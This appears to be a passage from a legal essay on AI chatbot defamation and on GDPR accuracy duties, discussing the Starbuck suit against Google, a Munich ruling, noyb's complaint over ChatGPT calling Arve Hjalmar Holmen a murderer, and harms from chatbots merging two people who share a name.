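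Starbuck had also complained about Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, in 2023 and 2024. The statements he is suing over came later, after Google had merged Bard into its Gemini products, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the lawsuit as one about Bard. His complaints about Bard matter only as evidence of what people at Google knew.

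When the Munich judges weighed Google's freedom of expression, they did consider whether anyone believed the accusation. German law protects opinions more than false statements of fact, and the judges classified the claim about dubious practices as partly an opinion. But they gave Google's freedom of expression less weight because an algorithm had generated the opinion, so it did not express any speaker's conviction. A company that denies its chatbot has beliefs may therefore avoid a charge of lying, but it also gives up an argument for legally protecting what the chatbot writes.

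### Can a chatbot confess for its maker?

Starbuck cites the output of Google's AI as evidence that Google acted deliberately. He alleges that this output included an admission of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and a count of 2,843,917 users who had received false statements about him from the AI.

Google's lawyers objected that Starbuck wanted the court to rely on the AI's admissions, even though most of his complaint is about how unreliable the AI is. Adams answered that a system that produces many false statements can still produce some true ones, and that she could not assume in Google's favour that the admissions were false. She said that for the claim of bias to prove malice, the AI would have to be able to examine its own programming, have found there that Google designed it to defame Starbuck, and have reported this accurately.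 She called the theory "sensational", a word that Calvert (2026) takes up in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, but she would not reject it before the parties had exchanged evidence.

Her decision follows from the low standard at this stage, but the theory is weak. A chatbot's statements are weak evidence of how its developers built it, and predicting text does not in itself give a model access to a count of other people's conversations. The figure of 2,843,917 resembles an invented date or page number, which can be just as precise.

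Google should be able to check the number against its own records, and its engineers can testify about the training. If those records supported the admission, they would be the real evidence; otherwise, the admission would be another fabricated claim about real people, namely Google's executives.

### Europe's duty to keep personal data accurate

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third, and received a 21-year sentence. In March 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained on his behalf to Norway's data protection authority. According to noyb, the reply was correct about his home town and the number and sex of his children.

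Some of these details could be right by luck, since a large Norwegian city is a reasonable guess for a Norwegian name. But however they got there, they make the accusation worse. Under the cluster version, they help make Holmen the referent, so the murder claim is about him and false. They also help his neighbours recognise him, and might persuade them to believe the rest.

noyb relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European law on personal information. Article 5 requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve. People can also demand corrections themselves. This differs from defamation in that Holmen doesn't have to show that anyone else read the reply or thought less of him because of it.

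The regulation applies to information "relating to" an identifiable person. In a 2017 case about a trainee accountant's exam paper, the European Court of Justice held that information can relate to someone through its content, its purpose or its effect. Information can therefore relate to someone it doesn't refer to. If a descriptivist showed that the content of a reply using Dana Orwin's name was really about the solicitor in Leeds, the reply's purpose would still be to inform a user about Orwin, and its effect would still be that Orwin lost a client. A regulator could therefore treat the reply as Orwin's personal data and as inaccurate.

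Deciding what a company must correct is harder, because the network holds no single sentence about a person that engineers could find and delete. In 2024 noyb complained about a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong, and reported that OpenAI said it could block information about him but not correct it. Hamburg's data protection authority argued that year that a language model doesn't store personal data, though its outputs can contain them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, later concluded that regulators must decide case by case whether a model contains personal data, because people can sometimes extract such data from it.

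By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT could search the web for people whom users asked about, and it no longer called Holmen a murderer. noyb objected that the false information might still be inside the model. There was probably nothing left to erase if the model had made up the murders only once. But if it had stored a description of Holmen as a murderer, search only kept that description out of its answers, and the model could repeat it whenever search was off. Asking about him in fresh conversations, with search disabled, would help a regulator tell which happened. The complaint makes allegations and does not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

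Companies can't use the GDPR this way because it protects only human beings. The Munich judges therefore didn't apply it, and the publishers had to rely on German law about a business's reputation.

### Harm without a false belief

The people and companies in these cases describe harms that depend on what readers do. Wolf River Electric claims to have lost $24.7 million in 2024 because of Google's statements. Starbuck says he fears an attack on his family by someone who thinks he abused children, and that police have arrested a person for threatening to kill him. He had received death threats before, so he may find it hard to prove which threats, if any, had to do with Google's output. That depends on what motivated the people who threatened him, so answering it doesn't require a theory of what the model believed.

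A false accusation can harm someone even if its readers aren't convinced. Someone choosing between two solicitors may think there is only a one in ten chance that Orwin stole from a client and still hire the other one, since they lose nothing by doing so. Orwin loses the work although nobody, human or machine, believes that she is a thief. An employer can reject an applicant over a similar doubt, and the applicant may never learn why. Walters found out what ChatGPT had written because Riehl checked it. If a chatbot's accusations appear only in private conversations, the person accused can't complain to the company in time to give it the notice on which a later claim might depend.

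When a model merges two people, it can also harm the one whose record is real. If the solicitor in Leeds lost her licence fifteen years ago and has since built another career, each answer about Orwin in Bristol reports her theft to someone who wasn't asking about her. She may also be blamed for whatever the model has mixed in from Orwin's life. Defamation law gives her little help with the report of the theft, because it is true. English law makes a narrow exception for old, legally spent convictions if the publisher acted with malice, but that would be hard to prove against a company that has never heard of her. European data protection law helps her more, because it restricts the use of criminal conviction records even when they are accurate.

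A crude correction can make things worse for both women. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off its answer rather than print certain names, including Brian Hood's. Such a filter stops the false accusation, but it matches only the letters of the name, so it can't distinguish between people who share it. If a company blocked "Dana Orwin", its chatbot would stop describing the solicitor in Bristol as a thief, but it also couldn't name her when someone asked it to recommend a solicitor. Nor could it name any other Dana Orwin, including any it had always described correctly.
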